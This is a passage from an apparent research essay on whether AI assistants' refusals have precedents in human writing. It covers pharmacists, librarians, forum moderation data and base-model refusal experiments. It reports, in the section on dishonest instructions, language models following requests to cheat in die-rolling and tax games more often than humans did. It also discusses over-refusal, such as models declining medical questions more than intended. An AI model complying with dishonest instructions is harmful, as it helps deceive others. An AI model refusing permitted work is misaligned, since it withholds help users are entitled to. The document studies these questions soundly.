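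Pharmacists also refuse on grounds of conscience. In these cases the prescription is valid and the customer has a right to the product, but the pharmacist has a personal moral or religious objection to supplying it, most often because it is emergency contraception. Bunge would not accept this kind of reason from a librarian. The American Pharmacists Association supports the individual pharmacist's right to step aside, provided that the patient can still get the medicine another way. US states differ on how far the law protects such refusals.

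Researchers test pharmacists much as Hauptman tested librarians, with actors known as simulated patients. Llor and Cots (2009), in *The sale of antibiotics without prescription in pharmacies in Catalonia, Spain*, sent actors without prescriptions to 197 pharmacies, although Spanish law required a prescription for antibiotics. The actors described symptoms and became more insistent if the pharmacist did not offer an antibiotic. They obtained one in 45% of the pharmacies. The rate was about 80% for a urinary infection, 35% for a sore throat and 17% for bronchitis. More than half of the pharmacists withheld the drug, but refusal was far from uniform even with a clear legal rule.

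Pharmacy staff also refuse when they should not. In *Access to Emergency Contraception for Adolescents*, Wilkinson and colleagues (2012) had callers posing as 17-year-olds phone pharmacies in five US cities. At the time, a 17-year-old could legally buy emergency contraception without a prescription. In about a fifth of the pharmacies that had it in stock, staff told the caller she could not get it under any circumstances. Whatever their motives, they were wrong about the rule. This is a human form of over-refusal, and a model trained on recordings of such calls would learn the error along with the refusal.

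A pharmacist's refusal is also hard to compare with a chatbot's because the pharmacist withholds a product. Information about the product is usually public, on a leaflet in the box and on many websites, and a pharmacist who will not sell the tablets may happily explain what they do. The customer cannot easily get the tablets elsewhere, so this refusal deprives them of much more than an assistant does by declining to state a published fact.

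Some of an assistant's work is closer to dispensing, though. An assistant that declines to write a fake message from a neighbour's bank withholds a product, much as a pharmacist does, because the message does not exist until somebody writes it. The same is true of an assistant that can operate software and declines to make a fraudulent payment. The pharmacist is a better precedent than the librarian for requests like these, but librarians, who mostly answer the questions they are asked, are the better precedent when the answer is on a library shelf.

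### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is one of the few studies that give people and language models the same wrongful request. One task was a die-rolling game in which players earn more money by reporting a higher number and can easily lie. In the relevant experiments, participants wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model, to report the numbers for them. Another game involved declaring income for tax.

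Human agents and language models both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the human agents did not comply, but the language models usually did. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating. Warnings that named the forbidden act worked best, but even they usually did not eliminate the cheating.

The models were GPT-4 and others from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size for current assistants. The human agents were ordinary participants playing for small sums, with no professional code to follow or licence to lose. Even so, the result answers one doubt about natural precedents, that people may not refuse such requests very often. In this setting most people refused, and they did so more often than models whose developers had trained them to refuse some requests.

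Human agents who refused to cheat left almost nothing for a model to learn from. They could just report the true die roll, so the record of a refusal is only an instruction to lie followed by a number, such as three. It contains no stated refusal or reason, and a reader who did not know the roll could not tell that anyone had refused.

### The argument from role

Even someone who accepts this evidence could object that professionals are the wrong model for an assistant, because their judgement relies on what they can observe and check. A pharmacist can see the customer, look up the prescriber's registration and phone the surgery. A librarian can notice that a patron is shaking and fetch a colleague. An assistant receives typed words from somebody it usually cannot identify, and although it can ask questions, it has few ways to check the answers.

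This objection is largely right for pharmacists. Their corresponding responsibility presupposes a prescription, a prescriber and a customer with a history. Without those, a pharmacist would have little to check. If an assistant asked for a medical licence before answering, the user would only have to type a number.

It is much less convincing for librarians. Bunge quotes the library educator Samuel Rothstein, who wrote that reference librarians serve "anonymous clients whose needs and capabilities they cannot really know". They also have to produce instant answers on almost any subject. That is a fair description of an assistant's situation too. Bunge wrote his guidelines for people in this position, and an assistant could follow several of them without eyesight or a telephone.

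A stated purpose is one ground for refusal that applies to assistants as well as librarians. If a user writes that he wants to poison his brother, an assistant has the same evidence as a librarian who hears him say it, and neither can be sure he isn't joking or drafting a story. The seriousness of the possible harm also applies to both, because it depends largely on what the user is asking for, and so does the privacy of third parties. Bunge's requirement to decide similar cases alike suits an assistant even better than a librarian. A librarian may hear an alarming question once in a career, while an assistant may receive it from thousands of people, most of them students, worried parents or novelists, so its decision about that message is in effect a policy for all of them.

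Grounds that rest on the professional's own circumstances, such as a licence or a religious objection, do not apply to an AI assistant. The remaining grounds do not lead to the behaviour that developers want. Bunge would have a librarian help unless the harmful purpose is reasonably clear, and an assistant that followed him would answer many questions that developers want it to decline, perhaps including Hauptman's. A developer can reply that the two kinds of help differ. Bunge's librarian points to a published book, leaves the reader to make sense of it, and is not supposed to interpret medical or legal texts at all. An assistant explains, adapts the explanation to the user's materials, and corrects the user's mistakes. If the help is greater, it seems reasonable to require less certainty about harm before withholding it. But that argument is the developer's own, because the library literature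 supplies the considerations to weigh but strikes a different balance between them.

Defenders of professional text as a source have a good answer to the objection that a model does not hold a professional's role. A model can learn why a pharmacist would telephone a colleague even if it cannot make the call itself. Professional codes and the discussions around them give reasons in general terms, and a reason such as "this would injure someone who has no say in it" applies even to a request that no pharmacist or librarian has ever received. Everyday excuses, such as having a shift on Saturday, do not transfer in this way. Developers can also borrow selectively from a profession, as when they model refusals on psychological practice, and leave out whatever depends on holding an office or a licence.

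How far this precedent extends depends on what a model learns from a stated reason. A model trained on a sentence such as "the librarian should refuse" could learn that librarians ought to protect confidentiality, and say so when asked, without becoming more likely to refuse a user's request for somebody's records.

### What the professions leave in writing

Professional codes of conduct are easy to find. Price reported in 2011 that IFLA, the international federation of library associations, had gathered codes of ethics from about 40 organisations. Such codes are short, public and written in plain language, but they are mostly lists of principles without examples of requests.

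Case discussions come closer to what a developer needs. The German university TH Köln has a collection of ethical dilemmas for library staff, *Edili*, which includes cases on bomb-making instructions, cannabis growing, assisted dying and suicide. Its index tags the bomb-making case with terrorism, censorship and the protection of minors. One case cites both the Slovenian study of suicide questions and a clause in which librarians reject restrictions on access to information. The cases describe the situation and the competing values, and the text at least includes the harmful request.

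Library schools use shorter versions. *the fiske report*, published in In the Library with the Lead Pipe, describes from memory exercises about a girl in black who wants a book on suicide and a dishevelled man who wants books on making bombs. An introductory class taught what a proper librarian would do, and history classes explained why the profession had taken its stand on intellectual freedom. The expected answer was presumably to help. A developer who collected such exercises to find examples of refusal would instead get well-argued examples of helping.

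Actual exchanges are rarer in public. Many libraries answer questions by online chat, which saves the patron's exact words and the reply. *Alternatives to Deception*, a post on a Princeton librarians' blog, summarises a 2004 article by Bruce Jensen, who objected to researchers sending fake questions to these services. He thought this wasted librarians' time and was unnecessary because researchers already had many real transcripts to study. Those transcripts would be the best place to look for a librarian declining a harmful request in writing. Given the codes and the field tests, they probably contain few such refusals, and a search would have to separate them from the many replies in which the librarian could not find the answer.

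A developer would also have trouble obtaining these records. The ALA's 1981 statement required librarians to protect each user's privacy "with respect to information sought or received". Bunge passes on advice to limit who can see search records, how long the library keeps them, and how fully they identify the client. Pharmacists have similar duties towards their customers. Forum moderators post their removal notices publicly, but a librarian who published a patron's question about suicide, even to show how well a colleague had handled it, could be breaking the profession's rules.

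## Online forums: rule enforcement as a written record

Public forums are the most likely place to find a refusal alongside the request it answers, because people post both requests and replies where anyone can read them. Volunteers also enforce forum rules every day, but they usually do so by removing the request, and their reason is rarely that the request could hurt someone.

### From request to removal on three sites

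Reddit has more than a million communities, called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. For example, a man might ask a car repair subreddit how to roll back his car's odometer before he sells it. AutoModerator, a bot that moderators can set up with lists of words and formatting requirements, may remove the post at once. If it doesn't, readers can report the post, and a human moderator decides whether it stays. Reddit's staff can also remove content that breaks site-wide policies.

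A moderator who removes a post may or may not explain why. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) describes public explanations, in which the moderator comments on the removed post and usually pins the comment to the top of the thread. Many moderators send a private message instead. The removed post disappears from the subreddit's main page, but people who have already joined the thread can still open it.

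Comments leave less behind. Reddit replaces a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator takes it down and "deleted" if its author does. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 4.6 million comments that moderators had removed between May 2016 and March 2017. More than a million of these were replies to other removed comments. Moderators had told the researchers that they often remove such replies because of the comment above them. If the man had asked his question in a comment, a reply such as "Don't do that, the buyer is relying on that number" could have disappeared with it.

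Posts that moderators remove can remain visible. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) describes a moderator of a comedy forum who found posts he had tried to remove still showing in his own comment history.

On Stack Exchange, experienced users can vote to close a question, and a moderator can close it alone. A notice above the question gives a reason from a short list, such as "off topic" or "unclear". Everyone can still read the question, but nobody can add an answer unless the community reopens it. If users or moderators delete it, most visitors can no longer see it. Closed questions are more useful than deleted ones to someone looking for precedents, because the request and the stated reason stay on one page. But the reason usually concerns whether the question suits the site, so a request that an AI assistant would refuse might get the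 same "off topic" notice as a harmless question posted on the wrong site.

Volunteers at Wikipedia's Reference Desk answer questions much as librarians would, but the desk's guidelines bar medical and legal advice. Anyone can edit the page, so any volunteer can enforce this rule when someone asks, for example, whether a rash looks infected. Some leave the question up and reply that the desk cannot advise on it. Others replace the question with a standard notice that explains the rule and recommends consulting a professional. The original question stays in the page's public history, but a program that copies only the current page will get the notice without the question.

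### What moderators remove

Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to know which rules hold across Reddit. They narrowed their collection to 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits and trained a separate program for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove. They then ran every program on all 2.8 million comments and kept those that at least 96 of the 100 programs predicted would be removed. They sorted these comments by topic and read samples to work out which norm the comments in each topic broke.

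Nearly all of the subreddits in the study shared eight norms. These forbid misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, links to pornography, attacks on Reddit, abuse of moderators, unwelcome opinions about Donald Trump, and telling people that they are too sensitive. None of the eight forbids asking for help with a harmful act. Among 36 narrower norms, the two closest to such a rule were bans on links to illegal video streams in some gaming subreddits and on diet advice in r/askscience, especially advice that promotes anorexia. Some subreddits also removed comments that only said thank you.

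This does not prove that moderators tolerate harmful requests. The study covered comments, whereas people usually put requests in posts. It also could not detect a norm that nobody had broken.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, gathered 11.8 million removal explanations that moderators and bots on Reddit posted to named users between 2021 and 2025. Bots posted 86% of them, judging by the account names. Where the researchers could assign a reason, 55% concerned the user's account, such as its being too new, and 19% concerned formatting. About 1.2%, or 131,000, concerned harmful or illegal content.

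That 1.2% is only a rough guide. The category includes copyright infringement, which has little to do with the requests that assistants decline, but leaves out "prohibited content", which the researchers counted as a breach of subreddit rules. The share also depends on who wrote the explanation: 0.6% for bots, 4% for moderators' personal accounts and 7% for accounts that a moderation team shares. Bots evidently deal mostly with procedural violations, while people handle more of the harmful material.

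The reasons for removing a post can be specific to one subreddit. *Why posts get removed from /r/DataIsBeautiful* (Olson, 2016) analysed three years of moderators' comments in a subreddit for charts and maps. The two main reasons for removal were that a post contained no data visualization and that it did not credit the visualization's creator. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studied the rules of 100,000 subreddits and found that they share some features but depend on each community's context.

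Moderators also enforce rules that nobody has written down. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested programs that predict removals on 50 chatbot-written comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. For 34% of the subreddits, the programs flagged more than 80% of these comments for removal. The paper acknowledges that the comments' artificial wording may have caused this. But if the result reflects what moderators do, a model trained on their removals would learn to avoid talking about moderators, which isn't useful for an assistant.

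### How often moderators explain themselves

Moderators and their tools removed 4% of the content on Reddit in 2020, and Reddit's staff removed another 2%, according to Axios' *Reddit removed 6% of content on its platform in 2020* (2021). For posts alone, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues put the share removed at a fifth in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019). They surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed, and more than a third did not understand why.

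Many removals come with no public reason. *Through the Looking Glass* examined more than 500,000 removals in the public moderation logs of 204 subreddits and found a lack of transparency. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha searched for 95 phrases typical of removal explanations in the pinned comments that moderators posted in two of Reddit's largest communities during June 2022. They found 257 explanations in r/AskReddit, which had 43 million members, and 379 in r/science, which had 31 million. These numbers are small for communities of that size, though the search would have missed explanations that were worded unusually or sent privately.

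Some moderators have good reasons for keeping quiet in public. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run forums, one manager says that he avoids correcting members in front of others because they find it humiliating and may hold a grudge. In his instructions to staff, he suggests a ban notice that reads only "Comments contravene our Code of Conduct". Another participant sees no value in leaving racist abuse on display. Both approaches leave little for a language model to learn from.

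The explanations that do appear mostly teach people how to use the forum. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations often taught users the community's norms. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The paper concludes that moderators may be underusing explanations.

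Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, much more strongly for harmful content than for account problems. The study was observational, so moderators may write more to people who are already difficult. Most users in every group never had another post removed. Still, the result gives moderators little reason to write the long, reasoned refusals that a developer might want to collect.

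### The argument from selection

A sceptic can accept that people write refusals on forums but argue that few will reach a model in usable form, because harmful requests and the replies to them are especially likely to go missing.

Moderators remove posts, but people who ask for help also often delete their own. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* found that users had deleted 48% of their posts in popular advice subreddits, compared with 20% in subreddits about technology. In the paper's separate sample of advice posts from 2018, users had deleted 52% and moderators had removed 10%. When a user deletes a post on Reddit, other people's comments remain, so a later copy may contain a refusal without the request that prompted it.

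Many people who disapprove of a request also never reply. Rossi and colleagues filmed friends and relatives who sometimes ignored a request from someone in the same room, and a stranger's post is easier to ignore. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, makes the related point that norm violations often go unpunished.

Finally, refusals may be lost after collection. Developers usually filter web text before they train on it, and a filter aimed at dangerous topics tends to remove pages based on their subject. A thread in which five people refuse to explain how to make a poison contains much the same vocabulary as one in which somebody explains it, so a crude filter would discard both. The size of this loss depends on the filter.

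These losses would also skew the surviving refusals toward milder requests, because moderators remove the worst requests fastest. A model's training data might then include many people declining to diagnose a rash but very few declining to help with a poisoning.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues recovered the text of removed comments by copying every comment as users posted it and checking a day later which ones were gone. A developer could partly solve this problem by saving requests the same way. But an early copy may capture a request before anyone has refused it, so the developer would have to copy the thread repeatedly until it disappeared.

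### A worked example

The table shows how many of 10,000 rule-breaking posts remain after each of these losses. The cautious column uses the 1.2% share of harmful content from Zhou and colleagues, and the generous column uses the 4% share found in explanations from moderators' personal accounts. The rate at which posters delete their own posts is close to Reagle's figures for advice subreddits. All the other percentages are invented.

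| What has to be true | Cautious assumption | Posts left | Generous assumption | Posts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post breaks a rule | – | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
| It concerns something harmful or illegal | 1.2% | 120 | 4% | 400 |
| It asks for help | 50% | 60 | 50% | 200 |
| Someone refuses in writing and says why | 40% | 24 | 60% | 120 |
| A copy of both texts escapes the moderators | 25% | 6 | 50% | 60 |
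| The author has not deleted the request | 50% | 3 | 50% | 30 |
| The page passes the training filters | 50% | 1.5 | 80% | 24 |

Between one and 24 complete pairs remain out of every 10,000 posts. The calculation multiplies the percentages as if they were independent, which they probably aren't. Moderators are more likely to remove a thread, and filters are more likely to remove a page, when the request is about poison than when it is about mileage, so the true number for serious harms could be lower.

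If the same rates applied to all 11.8 million explained removals in the data from Zhou and colleagues, about 1,800 pairs would remain under the cautious assumptions and 28,000 under the generous ones. That might be enough for a small collection of demonstrations, if someone could find them. But the pairs would be a minute part of the text in pretraining, so a developer would have little reason to expect a model to pick up refusals from them by chance.

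### A moderator's notice and an assistant's refusal

A developer might use removal notices instead of these pairs, since there are far more of them, but a notice differs from an assistant's refusal in who writes it and what it is for. The man with the car asked the subreddit's members for help, not the moderator, who is only deciding whether his post may stay. The moderator might write, "Removed under rule 4. Please include the make, model and year." This rejects the post, but it would be a very bad reply from an assistant because it implies that the man will get his answer once he adds those details.

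Forums' grounds for enforcing rules also often differ from an assistant's grounds for refusing. Rules about titles, account age or credit for a chart are specific to one community. Even the widely shared norms against slurs and personal attacks govern how members treat each other, whereas an assistant's refusal concerns what the user wants to do. These norms could help a model recognise abuse, but not learn what to say to someone who politely asks for help with fraud.

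The number of notices also overstates their variety. A bot that posts the same notice a million times is repeating a template that a person wrote once. The template is human text and may count as a natural precedent of some kind, but developers commonly remove duplicates before pretraining, which would leave only one copy.

Moderators' notices are a better precedent when an assistant has to follow someone else's local rules. A business might instruct the assistant on its car-parts website to discuss only car parts. If a customer asks for help with a divorce, the real reason for declining is that rule, and "We only deal with car parts here, but a family lawyer could help" resembles a good moderator's notice. Forums contain a great many refusals of this kind, but they are a small part of what people mean when they discuss whether AI systems should refuse harmful requests.

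### Replies that do fit

The main evidence that forums offer a precedent is the replies that ordinary members and staff write when a request is not removed. Suppose a woman asks on a health forum how many of her husband's heart tablets she can safely take for her own palpitations. A regular answers, "We can't advise on that here, because nobody can examine you and the wrong dose could be dangerous. Please ring your doctor today." The reply refuses, gives a reason and suggests an alternative, and an assistant could use it almost word for word.

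Some forums encourage members to refuse certain requests. In *Medical Disclaimer*, a staff notice on the website Physics Forums, Moonbear told members who describe symptoms that the answer would always be "Go see your doctor". Moonbear explained that disorders have overlapping symptoms and that a diagnosis needs a thorough examination in person. Members who followed the notice would have given the same sort of refusal to many different requests.

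The notice also described the site as "NOT qualified" to diagnose anyone, which sounds like inability. Whether such a reply counts as a refusal depends on who writes it. A physics student probably cannot diagnose a rash, while a doctor could make a decent guess but may decline because a guess from a typed description might do harm. Both can use the same words, so a developer who wants only real refusals would need to know something about the writer.

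Wikipedia's rule avoids some of this difficulty because it applies even to volunteers who are doctors. Wikipedia's editors have also argued in public about what the rule is for. On the medical disclaimer's talk page in 2015, one editor claimed that Wikipedia could not legally give medical advice, while according to the discussion's opening statement, the policy did not have consensus. A model could learn from such arguments, but not from a removal notice, that people disagree about the grounds for a refusal.

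The same discussion covered a test known as Kainaw's criterion, after the editor who proposed it. Under this test, a question is not a request for medical advice if someone could answer it completely without giving a diagnosis, a prognosis or advice on treatment. A volunteer may therefore explain how ibuprofen lowers a fever, but should not tell a parent how much to give a child who has been ill for three days. Such pairs of similar questions are valuable material for preventing over-refusal.

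Even so, these refusals cover a narrow range. They mostly protect the person asking from bad advice, rather than protecting others from someone who, for example, wants to defraud a buyer. They are strong evidence that people write refusals with reasons and alternatives, but weak evidence that they do so for the requests that worry AI developers most. The chatbots that Li and colleagues tested were also much less strict about specialised advice than about violent crime, so a model that copied the strictest health forums might refuse more medical questions than its developer wants.

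### What it would take to mine them

A developer who wanted these exchanges would do better to start with communities that leave questions up and answer them than to sample a whole platform. The developer would then have to find harmful requests and replies that decline them. Searching for "can't" would return many replies from members who didn't know the answer, so people or a well-tested program would have to read the results. They would also have to check the rest of each thread, because the comment directly below a refusal may give the harmful answer. Votes could help rank the replies, as in existing preference data from forums, and the developer would need to check recent threads for chatbot text. Finally, an editor would have to deal with reasons such as "rule 4", and replacing them with reasons that suit an assistant would make the refusals partly synthetic.

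Permission to use forum text is a separate problem. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish users' contributions under licences that allow reuse if the user gets credit and adapted versions carry the same licence. Lawyers disagree about how such terms apply to training a model. Reddit sells AI companies access to its data. Researchers without such a deal depend on whatever access remains. Reagle, for example, could no longer extend his data after losing access to Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts.

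A licence from the platform also doesn't mean that the person who wrote the post has agreed. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) notes that people on Reddit, including minors, discuss their health, sexuality and relationships in great detail. It cites a project on predicting suicide risk that used 8 million posts from mental health subreddits. Someone who asks about suicide one night and deletes the post the next morning has signalled fairly clearly that they don't want it kept.

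Chandrasekharan and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because they studied comments that moderators had removed. They consulted their ethics board, used only public data from Reddit's official interface, did not link comments to the users who wrote them, and left out anything users had deleted themselves. A developer could adopt the same limits, but leaving out what users had deleted would exclude about half the posts in popular advice subreddits. Training also differs from research on norms because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text. Removing usernames may therefore not protect someone who described an unusual illness.

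Asking for consent would be fairer. Some subreddits publish their moderation logs, and their moderators might agree to share the notices they wrote. The people who made the requests would be harder to persuade, or even to reach. Someone who once asked how to roll back a car's mileage, for example, has little reason to answer a stranger who wants to use the question.

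## What base models do before anyone teaches them to refuse

Researchers can test a base model to find out whether it learned to refuse from its training text, without searching that text for refusals. If people wrote all of the text and the model declines harmful requests, it must have learned to do so from the text, even if nobody can identify the passage responsible. The test covers sources that a search of forums would miss, such as a novel in which a chemist turns a customer away. It also covers refusals that the model combines from separate parts, none of which is itself a refusal.

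A base model's replies don't show that refusal has a precedent in human writing if chatbots wrote part of its training text, or if the replies only look like refusals. A prompt can also spoil the test by describing a character who would obviously decline.

### The 2024 experiment

Kissane and colleagues started the debate with a test in which they gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta. (The last number in each name is the model's size, in billions of adjustable values.) They gave the same instructions to a chat version of each model and scored every reply by its opening phrase.

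On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training, and Kissane and colleagues wrote that they had made the same mistake. They later credited Qi and colleagues (2024) with earlier evidence of refusals by base models, including a version of Llama 2 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2022.

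The gap between 48% and 3% is more informative than the 48% alone, because a model that apologised at random would do so about equally often in both cases. The 48% also doesn't estimate how often people refuse such requests in the training text. Kissane and colleagues made each model choose the most likely next token at every step, which exaggerates whatever is slightly more common. A model that gives a 30% probability to an apology after a certain request will apologise every time if no other opening has a probability above 10%. The method can also hide refusals, since a refusal with a probability of 40% never appears if some other reply has 45%.

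### Two models from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three models because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Sources such as books and code made up less than 10% of its training data and probably contained no chatbot refusals either. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful instructions.

LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralistic explanations. They were also unlike the padded excuses that linguists recorded when people turned down invitations. Some were "incompetent refusals", in which the model just repeated the instruction, so part of its behaviour may have been confusion.

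Kissane and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity when they refused. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, both released after ChatGPT, the base and chat versions seemed to represent refusal the same way, as if chat training had strengthened something already there. The match was poorer in LLaMA 1. The newer base models may have already picked up a chatbot's way of refusing from chatbot text, or LLaMA 1 may simply have been a weaker model. The experiment could not show which explanation was right.

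A reader of the post doubted that these were pure base models and suggested testing Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The researchers tried Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, a text collection assembled in 2020. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around the request, Pythia refused 13% of the harmful instructions and often produced nonsense. When the researchers added a short description of a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, Pythia refused all the harmful instructions, although many of the refusals were incompetent.

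The description mentions neither harm nor refusing. Kissane and colleagues had removed the same text from their test of LLaMA 1 because they worried that it would influence the model's answers. They warned readers not to rely on exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. Pythia's results support that warning, as a single paragraph moved the rate from 13% to 100%.

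The refusals by LLaMA 1 and Pythia are good evidence that training on text from before ChatGPT can lead a model to decline requests. They are weaker evidence that the models were unwilling to help, because the counts include responses where the model failed to help because it lacked the ability.

### Inability counted as refusal

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a base model 20 harmful requests, scores the replies by their opening phrases, and then reads them.

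| Reply | Number | Counted as a refusal by opening phrase | Refusal on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I won't help you hurt him." | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." | 4 | Yes | No |
| "I cannot do this. I've never used that program." | 2 | Yes | No |
| "I'm sorry you're going through this", followed by the help requested | 1 | Yes | No |
| "No. That would ruin her life." | 2 | No | Yes |
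| The request again, or nonsense | 5 | No | No |
| The help requested | 3 | No | No |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The phrase count gives a refusal rate of 50%, but reading the replies gives 25%. The count wrongly includes seven replies and misses two refusals. Kissane and colleagues expected their own count to miss some refusals and read replies as a check, but they did not publish a separate rate for incompetent replies. The real refusal rate for LLaMA 1 could therefore be well below half.

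Reading the responses doesn't remove all doubt, because a model that learned from people like the students who turned down the electric-shock study would reproduce their excuses. When a base model generates a claim that it has never used a program, it is imitating the sort of person who would write that, so it makes little sense to ask whether the claim is true of the model. The person it is imitating may be making an excuse.

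One of the researchers later suggested that the rates are high because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common on the internet. If so, the model learned the words for declining mainly from forum members who didn't know the answer but would have helped if they could.

This explanation fits LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals. It fits less well with the 3% refusal rate for harmless instructions, because people also fail to answer harmless questions. It could still be right if the harmful instructions were harder. Few people know how to write malware, but almost anyone can suggest a birthday present, so a model might have learned to produce "I don't know how" after the first request and not the second. Ruling this out would require testing harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

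### Chatbot text and filters in newer models

The more serious objection to the 2024 results is that the pretraining data may already have included instructions and answers. Lawrence Chan, commenting on the post, noted that the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes text generated by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Qwen 1.5's own data is unknown, but he suspected that it was similar. A model pretrained on such data has already had some of the training that used to happen in post-training. Some researchers, such as Maini and colleagues, have gone further and deliberately written refusals into pretraining data.

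Chan also noted that Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering can raise the rate of refusal without adding any text. Suppose 100 forum threads contain a request for help with odometer fraud, and people refuse in 20 and help in 80. A filter that removes three quarters of the helpful threads and a tenth of the refusals leaves 20 helpful threads and 18 refusals. The share of refusals rises from 20% to 47%, even though people wrote all of them. A cruder filter that removed both kinds of thread at the same rate would leave the share at 20%.

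At first Chan thought filtering probably explained the refusals better than chatbot text did. He withdrew that view after thinking about LLaMA 1. He took its refusals as a strong sign that something in the training text was responsible. He still found it plausible that filtering and chatbot text together explain why modern base models refuse more eloquently.

If a base model refuses because of how its training data was filtered, the refusals have a human source and only their frequency is misleading. But a model whose data is contaminated with chatbot text may be copying refusals that another company's post-training produced. This contamination can come from transcripts that users post online or from developers who generate training text with other models.

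### Tests from 2026

Two tests from October 2026 confirm that newer base models refuse some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured explicit refusals of harmful queries from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. On another set of harmful requests, the same models complied with 48%, 33% and 42% respectively. The two sets are not directly comparable, but Mistral's figures suggest that a base model can refuse rarely and still fail to give harmful help more than half the time. Off-topic or incoherent replies would account for that. The models' developers have not published the training text, so the results can't show where the refusals came from.

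Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data. They used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones written to sound unsafe. They put each prompt between the labels "User" and "Assistant" and sampled eight replies. A separate language model then read each reply in full and decided whether it was a refusal.

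The base model refused 56% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. About 27% of its replies to unsafe prompts contained harmful content, and roughly 17% were neither refusals nor harmful. It refused all eight times it was asked a question about committing a massacre, but it never refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Neither difficulty nor the mere presence of an alarming word explains results like these well.

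This is much better evidence of selective refusal than the 2024 test, but worse evidence that the refusals came from human-written text. One reply to the massacre question began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which is nearly word for word the sentence GPT-4o used in most of its refusals in the study by Li and colleagues. Olmo is very unlikely to have arrived at that sentence from human text alone.

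Olmo's documentation makes it plausible that its refusals came from chatbot text. After the main pretraining, its developers trained it further on a smaller, selected mixture of data, a stage called mid-training. According to Wang and colleagues, this mixture included synthetic questions and answers and step-by-step reasoning generated by models such as Google's Gemini. They also collected 1,800 documents from the pretraining and mid-training sources in which a paragraph opened with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". People write the first two phrases for many reasons, but "As an AI" nearly always comes from a chatbot or someone quoting one.

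*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports, based on phrase counts, that an Olmo 3 model refused 33% of adversarial prompts after pretraining, 45% after mid-training and 50% after further training on longer documents. Synthetic text from mid-training may explain part of the rise, but it cannot explain the initial 33%, which was measured before that stage.

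| Base model | Training text | Tested by | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Public, from before ChatGPT | Kissane and colleagues | 13%, or 100% with a description of an assistant |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Web text from before ChatGPT | Kissane and colleagues | About half |
| Mistral-7B | Not published | Yu and colleagues | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Not published | Yu and colleagues | 35% |
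| Llama-3-8B | Not published | Yu and colleagues | 48% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Published, includes text written by models | Wang and colleagues | 56% |

The rates come from different prompts and scoring methods, so they don't show that refusal has become more common over time. LLaMA 1's rate is level with Llama 3's, although it may include more incompetent refusals. No model in the table was trained only on human-written text, tested with a neutral prompt, and scored by a careful reading of its replies. Pythia's training text comes closest to being purely human-written, but a 12-billion-parameter model that often produces nonsense is a poor test of what models can learn from human writing. A capable model trained only on historical text would be a better test.

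### Phrase counts before and after ChatGPT

Contamination should be visible in the training text as phrases that were rare before November 2022 and common afterwards. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases that chatbots use about themselves. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It occurs about 730 times (0.28 per billion tokens) in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, a later collection that includes conversations with assistants. In a set of example dialogues for post-training, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens.

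These counts support the view that Pythia's refusals didn't come from modern chatbots. They also show that chatbot text was still very rare in at least one large collection from after ChatGPT's release. But they only cover how chatbots describe themselves. Resolving this dispute would take a similar before-and-after count of refusals such as "I can't help with that", and nobody seems to have published one.

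Such a count would be fairly easy, because Šekrst used a public index that can search both collections for an exact phrase. It would be harder to read a sample of the matches and check whether a harmful request came first and whether a person wrote the reply. Comparing pages from the same kinds of website would also help, since the Pile and Dolma differ in more than their dates.

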